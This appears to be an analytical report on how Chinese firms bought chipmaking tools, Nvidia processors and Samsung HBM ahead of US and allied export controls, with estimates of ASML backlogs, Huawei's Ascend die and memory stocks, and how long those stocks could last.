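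The American companies' growth is hard to see in customs data. Hsiao's figures show China's tool imports from the United States falling by 4 percent in 2023, while imports from Japan rose by 28 percent and those from countries other than the United States, Japan and the Netherlands rose by 34 percent. This is partly because US toolmakers have moved production to factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The three US companies' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

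### Front-running the controls

Buyers trying to beat the controls would have taken delivery before each deadline, bought less afterwards and concentrated on the tools that faced new restrictions. Much of the 2023 data fits this pattern. Dutch lithography imports peaked around both Dutch dates, then fell by 41 percent in January 2024 and by another 41 percent in February. Lithography imports also grew far faster than those of other tools. Imports of Japanese tools grew fastest in July and December 2023. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July, but it had no deadline in December, so something else must have driven the growth that month.

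The buying was large enough to affect national trade figures. Dutch exports of all goods to China were 29.5 percent higher in October 2023 than a year earlier, while the European Union's trade with China was falling, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, attributed the surge to a Chinese buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

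Long delivery times weaken this interpretation. A scanner ordered after the US rules of 17 October 2023 could not have arrived by November, though some reports linked that month's imports to those rules. Jan-Peter Kleinhans of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung put ASML's delivery time at about 18 months, according to TrendForce's *Surge in Chip Manufacturing Equipment Imports from the Netherlands to China* (2023). Scanners that left the factory in the last quarter of 2023 would then have been ordered in mid-2022, before the US imposed rules on all of China and the Dutch agreed to add their own.

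Those orders could still have been precautionary. By mid-2022 SMIC had been on the Entity List for a year and a half, and the Dutch government had cancelled SMIC's licence to import an EUV scanner in 2019, so Chinese chipmakers had reason to expect more restrictions. A buyer already in the queue could also have taken delivery sooner to beat the Dutch deadline.

By ASML's own estimate, the Dutch deadline can explain only part of the surge. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told investors in October 2023 that the restrictions due in January 2024 would have covered 10 to 15 percent of the company's 2023 shipments to China, according to the call transcript from ASML (2023). That is between €0.6 billion and €1.0 billion. Sales to China grew by €4.2 billion in 2023, so even if customers bought all of those machines only because of the deadline, they would account for less than a quarter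 of the growth. Wennink had an interest in telling investors that the controls would cost little, but ASML's rising sales in 2024 suggest that the estimate was roughly right.

The controls may have cut the rush short. In December 2023, weeks before the Dutch ban began, ASML cancelled deliveries of some of its best machines to China at the US government's request. Without the cancellations, that month's imports would have been even higher.

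Imports stayed high after the January deadline, which also suggests that buyers were not only rushing to beat it. They fell in early 2024, but in February they were still twice as high as a year before. ASML's sales to China in the first quarter were only about an eighth lower than in the previous quarter, and by the third quarter they had reached a new high. TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10%-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024) shows that the company had expected the restrictions to reduce its sales there, but they rose by 40 percent.

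Chinese firms may have been buying ahead of controls that no government had yet announced. CSIS favours this explanation, noting that the US government had said it would update its rules every year. It would account for the heavy buying of unrestricted machines in 2024, when American, Japanese and Dutch officials were discussing tighter limits. But a firm that fears a ban at some unknown date has reason to buy constantly, so its purchases would show no peak and look like ordinary expansion.

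### Expansion in older types of chip

In 2023, China spent 59 cents on imported lithography scanners for every dollar it spent on imported etching and deposition tools, up from 26 cents in 2022. A fab needs these tools in fairly stable proportions, so building more fabs should not by itself have changed the ratio.

That mismatch has explanations other than hoarding. China imported 78 Dutch lithography machines in 2022, down from 93 the year before, so some fabs may have had their other tools and been waiting for lithography machines. In that case, the 176 machines that arrived in 2023 would have completed production lines already under construction. Chinese toolmakers also supply some etching and deposition tools, which customs data omit, but they supply very few lithography machines. Less than 5 percent of the lithography machines in Chinese fabs were Chinese-made in 2021, according to data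 that the Guangzhou chipmaker CanSemi presented at an industry forum.

There is good evidence that the expansion was real. In June 2024 the trade group SEMI estimated that Chinese chipmakers would raise their capacity by 15 percent that year and by 14 percent in 2025, to 10.1 million wafers a month. Each increase is about 1.2 million wafers a month, several times SMIC's additions in 2020. Tom's Hardware reported that 18 new Chinese fabs were due to start operating in 2024. These were forecasts, but the buildings for fabs due to open within months must already have existed.

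Companies in nine provinces and cities imported Dutch lithography systems in January and February 2024. Shanghai took $303 million of them, Beijing $145 million, Shandong and Sichuan $131 million each, and Guangdong $117 million. These areas contain SMIC's fabs, but also those of foreign companies such as TSMC and Texas Instruments, which had less reason to fear losing access to the equipment. The data are not broken down by company.

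Wennink argued that Chinese demand for older chips would last. He told investors that China accounted for more than half of the world's investment in renewable energy and was adding capacity to make electric vehicles, industrial electronics and telecoms networks, all of which can use older chips. China also imported more semiconductors by value than oil, so its chipmakers had a large domestic market to win. ASML gains if investors believe this, but tool spending in China fell by only 0.5 percent in 2025, to $49.3 billion, according to SEMI. A country that had merely brought forward several years of purchases would have cut back more.

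As with SMIC in 2020, a purchase can be both expansion and front-running if a chipmaker equips its new fabs sooner than it had planned because it fears controls.

### Old orders

ASML gave a third explanation, that it was filling a backlog of Chinese orders. World demand for scanners exceeded supply in 2021 and 2022, and Wennink said that ASML had filled "significantly less than 50%" of its Chinese customers' orders over the previous two years. Customers elsewhere then postponed deliveries because chip sales were weak, so ASML sent the scanners to China instead.

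If this is right, most of the machines should date from orders placed in 2022 or earlier, and ASML's deliveries should have held up while new orders fell. Both were true in 2023. Wennink said customers had booked most of that year's Chinese shipments in 2022 and paid in advance. ASML's new orders worldwide fell from €30.7 billion in 2022 to €20.0 billion in 2023, but it delivered 449 lithography machines, up from 345. Industry-wide tool sales fell 1.3 percent that year, according to SEMI (2024), so other chipmakers were holding back. According to TrendForce, Wennink said his Chinese customers were "happy to take the machines that others don't want" because their fabs were ready.

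The backlog explains 2024 less well. In October 2023, Wennink did not expect ASML to repeat that year's volume of deliveries to China, because so much of it had come from the backlog, but sales to China rose by €2.5 billion. In January 2025, his successor, Christophe Fouquet, was still attributing the sales to the 2022 backlog, according to *Dutch exports to China tumble* (Bermingham, 2025).

Whether the backlog was big enough to explain both years depends on a number that ASML did not publish. Its sales to China in 2023 and 2024 exceeded the 2022 level by €10.9 billion in total. Suppose that it sold €2.2 billion of systems to China in 2021 as well as in 2022, and filled a fraction f of the orders it received. The unfilled orders were then worth

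4.4/f - 4.4

billion euros. If ASML filled 45 percent of orders, the backlog was €5.4 billion, half of what it would need to be. If ASML filled 30 percent, the backlog was €10.3 billion, nearly enough. Both percentages fit Wennink's description, though "significantly less" suggests something nearer the lower one. This calculation ignores cancelled orders and changes in price, but it shows that old orders could plausibly explain all of the extra sales in 2023, which came to €4.2 billion, and at least part of those in 2024.

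Later developments also support ASML's account. China's share of its sales fell in the last quarter of 2024, and Counterpoint Research, in *ASML’s 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025*, expected the share to settle in the low 20s percent in 2025, mostly because the backlog was gone and only partly because of export controls.

But the backlog explains only when the machines arrived, not why Chinese chipmakers ordered so many. They ordered more than twice as many scanners as ASML could deliver, after they had seen Huawei and SMIC lose suppliers. Some may have ordered more than they needed, either as insurance against controls or because they expected ASML to fill only part of each order. If so, part of the 2023 surge was stockpiling delayed by the backlog.

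The backlog also applies only to ASML. The other four toolmakers usually deliver faster, and their sales to China grew by more than a third between 2022 and 2024. Old orders probably explain most of the jump in scanner imports in 2023. Expansion and fear of further controls better explain the imports of other tools and much of the importing in 2024, but the trade data do not show how much each contributed.

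### Machines left uninstalled

The evidence of stockpiling comes mostly from toolmakers' remarks to investors, which are weaker evidence than unused tools would be. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. In August an executive at Lam Research described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS, which collected these remarks, concludes that many of the tools were probably still waiting to be installed.

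The remarks do not fully support that conclusion. A chipmaker may also need time to digest machines it has already installed, because engineers have to adjust them to its process and salespeople have to find customers for the chips. The purchases CSIS describes included spare parts, which fabs normally keep in storage. None of the executives gave a figure for idle machines. They were also explaining to investors why sales to China would soon fall, and excess buying sounds better as a reason than customers switching to another supplier.

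Wennink's earlier statement that Chinese fabs were ready for the tools is evidence against stockpiling, at least for 2023. The two accounts could both be true if the first machines filled finished fabs and later ones arrived faster than builders could complete new fabs. ASML is in a good position to know, since it services the scanners it sells. But the remarks support only the conclusion that some Chinese firms had more tools in mid-2024 than they could use immediately.

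### The House committee and CSIS

The House committee's leaders said in their first letters to the toolmakers that China was stockpiling, and the committee's report describes "vast stockpiles of sophisticated" equipment. But the committee's evidence concerns sales, and it did not establish how many of the machines were in use. The committee objects to China having the tools at all, so whether they were in use hardly matters to it.

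The committee found that state-owned companies provided 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. All five toolmakers had SMIC, YMTC and three less well-known chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, among their 30 largest customers in China. The committee links the last three to Huawei, and the US government did not list them until December 2024.

Across four of the toolmakers, 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were under US restrictions by the time of the report. That share includes sales made before the government restricted the buyer. It also includes sales to companies on either of two lists that do not limit tool exports, one for investment and one for links to the Chinese military. The committee alleged no breach of the law. The figure shows that companies likely to face controls bought heavily while they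 still could, which is consistent with front-running. The same pattern would also appear if officials choose to restrict the companies that are buying the most advanced tools.

The committee also suspects that controls on named companies redirected sales more than they reduced them. It says Lam may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted companies to newer ones that had taken their place. The toolmakers based outside the United States sold much more to restricted companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. It made 129 that year, so China received at least 65, worth about €4.8 billion at the average price. The committee therefore wants the allies to bar these tools, and parts for them, from the whole of China.

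CSIS used many of the same kinds of figures but focused more on how the controls had hurt the United States. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that controls on US exports gave American toolmakers a reason to manufacture abroad, which reduced US manufacturing jobs without keeping the tools from China. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers had begun to demand that suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep US citizens out of their supply chains. Allen concludes that "half measures" bring nearly all the costs of a strict policy but few of the benefits.

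Despite this difference, both reports hold that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls, and that milder rules would not change that aim. They also argue that toolmakers would lose little in the long run by selling less to China, because chipmakers elsewhere would build fabs to make the same chips. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made a similar point to investors in July 2024, saying that ASML forecasts world demand for wafers and that it does not matter to the company which country makes them.

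The buying may also have held back Chinese toolmakers, according to CSIS. It estimates that they supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought in 2023, and their research spending had grown more slowly since 2021. CSIS considers two explanations for the slowdown plausible. The controls may have cut the toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, or chipmakers may have needed fewer Chinese tools because they were spending so much on foreign ones while they could still get them. If the second explanation is right, buying ahead of the controls gave chipmakers more foreign tools but delayed the domestic industry that would have to replace them.

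## AI processors and high-bandwidth memory bought ahead of controls

Chinese companies bought finished AI processors and parts for making them before US export controls covered them. Internet companies and AI developers bought the finished processors from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and probably installed most of them quickly. Huawei stockpiled parts for its own Ascend AI processors. Analysts estimate that it obtained two to three million dies from TSMC and perhaps ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung. Under one widely cited forecast, the memory would run out by the end of 2025, but some of it seems to have lasted into 2026.

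### Nvidia's processors

After BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia could no longer sell China the H800, a processor it had scaled back to fit the 2022 rules, but the H800s already in China kept working. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek designed its models partly around the H800's weaknesses, according to CSIS's March 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

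Nvidia then designed a weaker processor for China, the H20, and reportedly shipped about a million of them there in 2024. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what Nvidia sold or failed to sell. Hopper is the processor generation that includes the H20 and the more powerful H200. The first figure comes from CSIS and the next three from Nvidia (2025). The licensed H20 sales come from Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises an Nvidia filing, and the 2026 figure comes from Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

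| Period | Item | $ billion | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to 26 January 2025 | All sales to Chinese customers, probably mostly H20s | 17 | CSIS |
| 27 January to 9 April 2025 | H20 sales before the licence requirement | 4.6 | Nvidia |
| 9 to 27 April 2025 | H20 sales that Nvidia could not complete | 2.5 | Nvidia |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments | 4.5 | Nvidia |
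| Up to late 2025 | H20 sales under licence | About 0.05 | Game Industry Library |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Hopper sales under licence | 2.4 | Caixin |

Nvidia sold H20s unusually fast in early 2025. It took in $4.6 billion from them in just over ten weeks, or about $1.9 billion a month, while all its Chinese sales had averaged $1.4 billion a month the year before. H20 sales for the quarter would have reached $7.1 billion without the licence requirement. Some customers may have been buying before new controls took effect. But DeepSeek's success that January had also set off a rush for computing power, and CSIS notes that Alibaba and other Chinese firms announced massive chip purchases. The 2024 average is also too low a benchmark if Nvidia's Chinese sales were already rising that year.

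There is little sign that buyers stored the processors. DeepSeek had to temporarily stop accepting new users, which CSIS attributes to a shortage of computing capacity, and a company short of capacity has no reason to leave processors in storage. The H20 purchases look more like front-running or ordinary demand than stockpiling.

Nvidia complained that the licence requirement gave it no grace period to sell its existing stock, according to a call transcript from VectorShift. In April 2025 it first expected a $5.5 billion charge (Nellis, Freifeld and Shetti, 2025, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). It later cut the charge by about $1 billion by reusing some materials (Fortune, 2025). The charge covers goods and commitments that stayed with Nvidia, so it reflects what Chinese customers did not get.

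US officials agreed to license the H20 again that summer. Fortune (2025) reported in August that they expected 15 percent of the revenue in return but had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, although a buyer who feared another ban would have ordered as many as the licences allowed. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

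Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese technology companies still wanted the H20 but that their government was pressing them not to buy it. They predicted that Beijing would relent once Huawei ran out of memory for its own processors.

Chinese purchases recovered somewhat in 2026, although by then Nvidia was offering a better product. It had begun delivering H200s in very small numbers by mid-July, according to a US official cited by Caixin. In August Nvidia still assumed that it would sell no data-centre processors to China in the following quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion worth, about 2 percent of its total reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

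On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. The halt raised doubts about the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Any H200 stockpile must be small, because the $2.4 billion equals only about seven weeks of Nvidia's Chinese sales in the year to January 2025.

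Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers do not cover all the processors Chinese companies use. Industry sources told CSIS that smugglers were bringing large numbers of H100s into China by early 2024. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia processors in foreign data centres, as Patel and colleagues describe in the case of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A company that can rent processors abroad has less need to stockpile them at home, at least for work that does not send Chinese users' data out of China.

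### Samsung's memory

The evidence of stockpiling is much stronger for HBM. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) cites three sources who said Chinese companies had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early 2024 because they expected US restrictions. One source said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and some start-ups, and they mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best HBM then available.

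Samsung was almost the only company that could supply Chinese firms with HBM. Of the other two makers, Micron had avoided selling HBM to China since 2023, and SK Hynix had sold all its 2024 production. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI processors, according to Patel and colleagues. Its large Chinese share therefore partly reflects weak sales elsewhere, as ASML's did in early 2024.

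Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks, including 7 million shipped between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced its HBM controls, and 31 December, when suppliers had to comply in full. Including other suppliers and routes, they put the total at 13 million.

Memory takes months to make, so if Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in a month, it must have started most of them before the announcement, either for Chinese orders or in the hope of selling them elsewhere. Reports of the planned controls had been circulating since the summer. Samsung has not confirmed any of these figures.

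The new rule covered the type of memory that Chinese companies had been buying. It barred stacks that move more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. CSIS takes this to mean that HBM2E needed a licence, while the older HBM2 could still be sold for purposes other than AI. Patel and colleagues say the rule covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E. CSIS's reading is more convincing, partly because US officials told CSIS that HBM2 was the type they meant to leave on sale.

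It is less clear whether Huawei acquired its share legally. According to CSIS's March 2025 paper, the delay gave Huawei ample time to buy HBM legally. But the August 2020 product rule already restricted foreign-made chips bound for Huawei. Other Chinese companies could buy HBM2E freely until December 2024, and Patel and colleagues say Samsung's customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Those transfers to Huawei may have needed licences even where the original sales did not.

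Epoch AI, a research group that models AI chip production, assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that each holds 16 gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, its assumed price for smuggled HBM, Huawei's share would be worth about $2.5 billion, or 18 billion yuan.

Huawei's accounts neither confirm nor rule out a purchase of that size. Its stock of raw materials did not grow in 2024, but its manufacturing work in progress grew by 20.7 billion yuan. The memory could be part of that increase if Huawei had begun building it into processors. The increase could equally be phones and network equipment, and intermediaries may still have held some of the memory at the end of the year.

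### TSMC's dies

Huawei also needed dies to do the computing. The Ascend 910B has one die and four stacks of memory, and the more powerful 910C has two of the same dies and eight stacks. TSMC made many of these dies for intermediaries acting on Huawei's behalf, in violation of US export controls. Huawei was evading existing controls rather than buying ahead of new ones, since the 2020 rules had already barred it from ordering the dies.

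Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues put the figure at more than 2.9 million. An earlier SemiAnalysis report estimated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers, which works out to roughly $170 per die.

SMIC would have needed its entire 7 nm output at that time for six to nine months to make as many dies as Huawei got from TSMC. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of these dies, and one of its sources said that about 16 were fully functional when SMIC made them. SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm lines, so it could have made at most 320,000 fully functional dies a month, and only if it made no phone processors.

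Teardowns support the claim that Huawei was still using this stock in 2025. Notebookcheck reported that TechInsights took apart 910C processors and found dies from TSMC. The memory was HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

The teardowns don't show what share of 910Cs used foreign dies, because SMIC was also making dies of the same design. No Chinese alternative to foreign HBM was available in quantity, so nearly every 910C made in 2025 must have contained foreign memory.

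### How many processors the parts could make

A 910C needs both kinds of part, so the scarcer one sets the limit. Some processors also fail during packaging. If D is the number of dies, H the number of memory stacks and y the share of processors that survive packaging, Huawei can make

N = y × min(D/2, H/8)

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. The table shows N, in millions, for several estimates of the stock. The last column assumes that every processor works, as Patel and colleagues do to get 1.6 million 910Cs from 13 million stacks.

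| Stock | Scarcer part | y = 75% | y = 80% | y = 90% | y = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million dies, ample memory (CSIS) | Dies | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2.9 million dies, 13 million stacks (Patel and colleagues) | Dies | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 million dies, 10.4 million stacks (Epoch AI's share for Huawei) | Memory | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Dies from SMIC as needed, 13 million stacks | Memory | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

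On the larger estimates, the stocks of dies and memory were closely matched. The 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks of HBM, and Huawei had between 10.4 and 13 million. Memory became the constraint because SMIC could make more dies, while no Chinese company could yet make much HBM. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would be delayed by the shortage of memory.

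Better packaging lets Huawei make more processors from the same stocks of dies and memory. Raising the packaging yield, y, from 75 to 90 percent increases output by a fifth, which is equivalent to another 2 million memory stacks when Huawei has 10.4 million. Patel and colleagues expected the memory maker CXMT to produce that many stacks in all of 2026. Huawei had room to improve, since Notebookcheck describes the 910C as poorly packaged and prone to thermal problems.

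### When the memory ran out

Forecasts of when the memory would run out were closer than they may seem. In March 2025, CSIS cited industry sources who said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production. That September, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei entered 2026 with enough for another 280,000 910C chips.

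Epoch AI reaches that number by subtraction. It estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from the stock in late 2024 and 2025. Those processors contain 6.08 million stacks, and at an 80 percent yield, Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. That leaves 2.8 million of the original 10.4 million, enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000 of them.

The remainder is far more sensitive to the yield than total output is. With the other assumptions unchanged, Huawei could make a further

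1.3y - 0.76

million 910Cs. At a yield of 75 percent that is 215,000, at 90 percent it is 410,000, and at 60 percent only 20,000. Huawei's share of the memory matters as much. If it received 70 percent of the 13 million stacks instead of 80, it would have had enough for 150,000.

The forecast by Patel and colleagues is also consistent with their own production figures. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all but those 653,000 were 910Bs, the two years' processors would contain about 7.9 million stacks. At CSIS's yield of 75 percent, Huawei would have used 10.5 million stacks to make them, almost exactly the share of the stock that Epoch AI assumes it had. The two forecasts differ mainly because Epoch AI subtracts only the last part of 2024 production from the stock and assumes a slightly higher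 yield.

If Huawei made fewer processors in 2025, it would have had much more memory left. Bloomberg, cited by Particle.news, reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies that it made only about 300,000 in 2025. Using 300,000 in Epoch AI's calculation leaves enough memory for 590,000 more, close to the reported plan. The match may be a coincidence, but Huawei is unlikely to have planned 600,000 processors without some idea of where it would get the memory.

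The stock therefore probably did not run out by the end of 2025, though this conclusion is based on models rather than a count of Huawei's inventory. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both start from the same total of 13 million stacks, so an error in that number would affect both estimates. Epoch AI also calculates that smuggled memory saved enough of the stock in 2025 for another 150,000 910Cs, but calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

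Even if some memory remained, it was scarce by 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks that year to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography tools. They favour strict controls, and a forecast that Huawei was about to run out of HBM helps their case, but Huawei's own designs for 2026 also suggest a shortage.

### Replacing the stock

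Huawei split its next processor, the Ascend 950, into two versions. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which CXMT could make in large quantities. Epoch AI infers the memory type partly from a purported photograph in which the memory is too far from the dies to be HBM. The 950DT uses HBM and was due in the last quarter of 2026.

The 950PR's memory supplies data at half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt, because this stage depends more on calculation than on memory speed. To generate the answer, the processor must read the model's data repeatedly, so Huawei reserved its HBM for the 950DT.

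The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. Its total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report it cites.

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stored foreign HBM, including the amount saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
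| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs was roughly right. They also considered slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei exceeded their forecast mainly by building a less versatile processor that did not need the HBM it lacked.

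By these estimates, Chinese HBM went into about a third of the Ascends that used HBM in 2026, and stockpiled HBM went into more than half. CXMT's contribution came late in the year. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expected CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor, so most of that increase could not reach customers before 2027.

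CXMT's HBM also does not directly replace the Samsung stock. The 950DT needs faster memory than HBM2E, in stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so Huawei could not use its old 16-gigabyte stacks in the new processor and had to keep making 910Cs to use them up. The old memory had a limited useful life because each year the 910C fell further behind the processors customers could buy or rent elsewhere.

Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output of processors with HBM will depend on supplies from CXMT, XMC and smugglers. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM have about the computing power of 120,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a processor that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM could support the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, or about 1 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce.

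## Chipmaking tools since 2025 and how long they could last without suppliers

Chinese chipmakers kept buying foreign tools after the surge of 2023 and 2024, and by September 2026 two of them reportedly had enough lithography scanners for three years of growth. That reserve would be much less useful if suppliers also stopped maintaining the scanners already in use. A bill before the US Congress would end both sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China. Estimates of when Chinese-made scanners could replace foreign ones range from about 2028 to 2038.

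### Purchases after the peak

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). With servicing included, China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. ASML expects China's share to be about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

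Unit sales suggest that China's share of ASML's sales fell in 2025 mainly because ASML sold more to other countries during the AI boom, not because Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled enough machines. Those other sales probably included EUV scanners, which China cannot buy. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which favours tighter controls, estimates that Chinese companies received about 90 of ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's worldwide output of immersion scanners was 129 in 2024 and about 130 in 2025. If these figures are right, China took roughly 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in both years.

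WinFuture notes that the CTS estimates cannot be confirmed from ASML's published accounts. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also arrives at about 90 scanners for 2024, by multiplying the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold by the 70 percent of such sales that went to China. CTS may have calculated its 2024 number the same way rather than counting scanners.

Sales of chipmaking tools to China show some signs of decline. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers based outside the United States sold slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025. For 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's Chinese sales at up to $9 billion, apparently per year, compared with AEI's figure of nearly $12 billion for 2024, more than a third of ASML's revenue. If sales elsewhere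 had stayed the same, that drop would have cut China's share from about 35 percent to 29 percent. The rest of the fall to 20 percent would have to come from sales growth in other countries.

Chinese demand for scanners may not have fallen even in 2026. In July, Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts that the company would again ship about 130 immersion scanners that year. ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could make. In 2023 Chinese chipmakers had received scanners that other customers postponed, but by 2026 they were probably competing with those customers. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that fab construction would support it in 2027 and beyond. The absolute figures also point to a moderate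 decline in Chinese purchases, which stockpiles can explain only in part.

China's purchases from American toolmakers held up better in 2025 than its direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States. Those imports fell by more than 34 percent, to about $2 billion, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs data. Imports from Singapore rose by more than 17 percent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Together the three countries shipped about $11.1 billion of tools to China, roughly 16 percent more than in 2024.

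Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the increase came mainly from American toolmakers continuing to expand in Southeast Asia. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 financial years, about nine times the value of China's direct imports from the United States. That revenue includes servicing, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but servicing could not account for most of the gap.

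### Three years of expansion

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough ASML DUV scanners for three years of expansion, according to a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). If the report is right, the two firms are stockpiling, because scanners meant for fabs that will open in 2028 or 2029 go well beyond what normal production needs. Earlier evidence of uninstalled machines came mostly from toolmakers' vague remarks about customers "digesting" their purchases.

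The three-year figure assumes that companies expand at the rate they planned. A company with 90 scanners in storage that installs 30 a year in new fabs would use them up in three years. If high memory prices led it to build twice as fast, they would last 18 months, and if it stopped building, they would never run out. CXMT and YMTC are carrying out their largest expansions yet because of a worldwide memory shortage, according to Nikkei Asia, so they may use up their scanners sooner than planned.

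The figure of 90 scanners is invented, but the CTS estimates suggest an upper limit for the immersion models. China received about 180 NXT:1980i scanners in total in 2024 and 2025, when contract chipmakers such as SMIC and Hua Hong were also expanding. CXMT and YMTC would have installed some of the scanners they bought, so their combined reserve of immersion scanners is probably well below 180.

A reserve of scanners also helps only if the companies can get everything else that a new fab needs. YMTC is on the Entity List, and its fabs use many etching and deposition tools. If it cannot get enough of these, some scanners will stay in storage for longer, and the reserve will last more than the "three years" without YMTC being any better off. It still makes sense to store scanners first, because Chinese companies already make many of the other tools.

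CTS counts 343 immersion scanners delivered to China since 2012, including 270 NXT:1980i models. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that those 270 can make 7 nm chips. China also has 28 of the more advanced NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i models. CTS does not know how many of these machines still work. It estimates that more than half arrived in 2024 and 2025, which would make much of the fleet nearly new.

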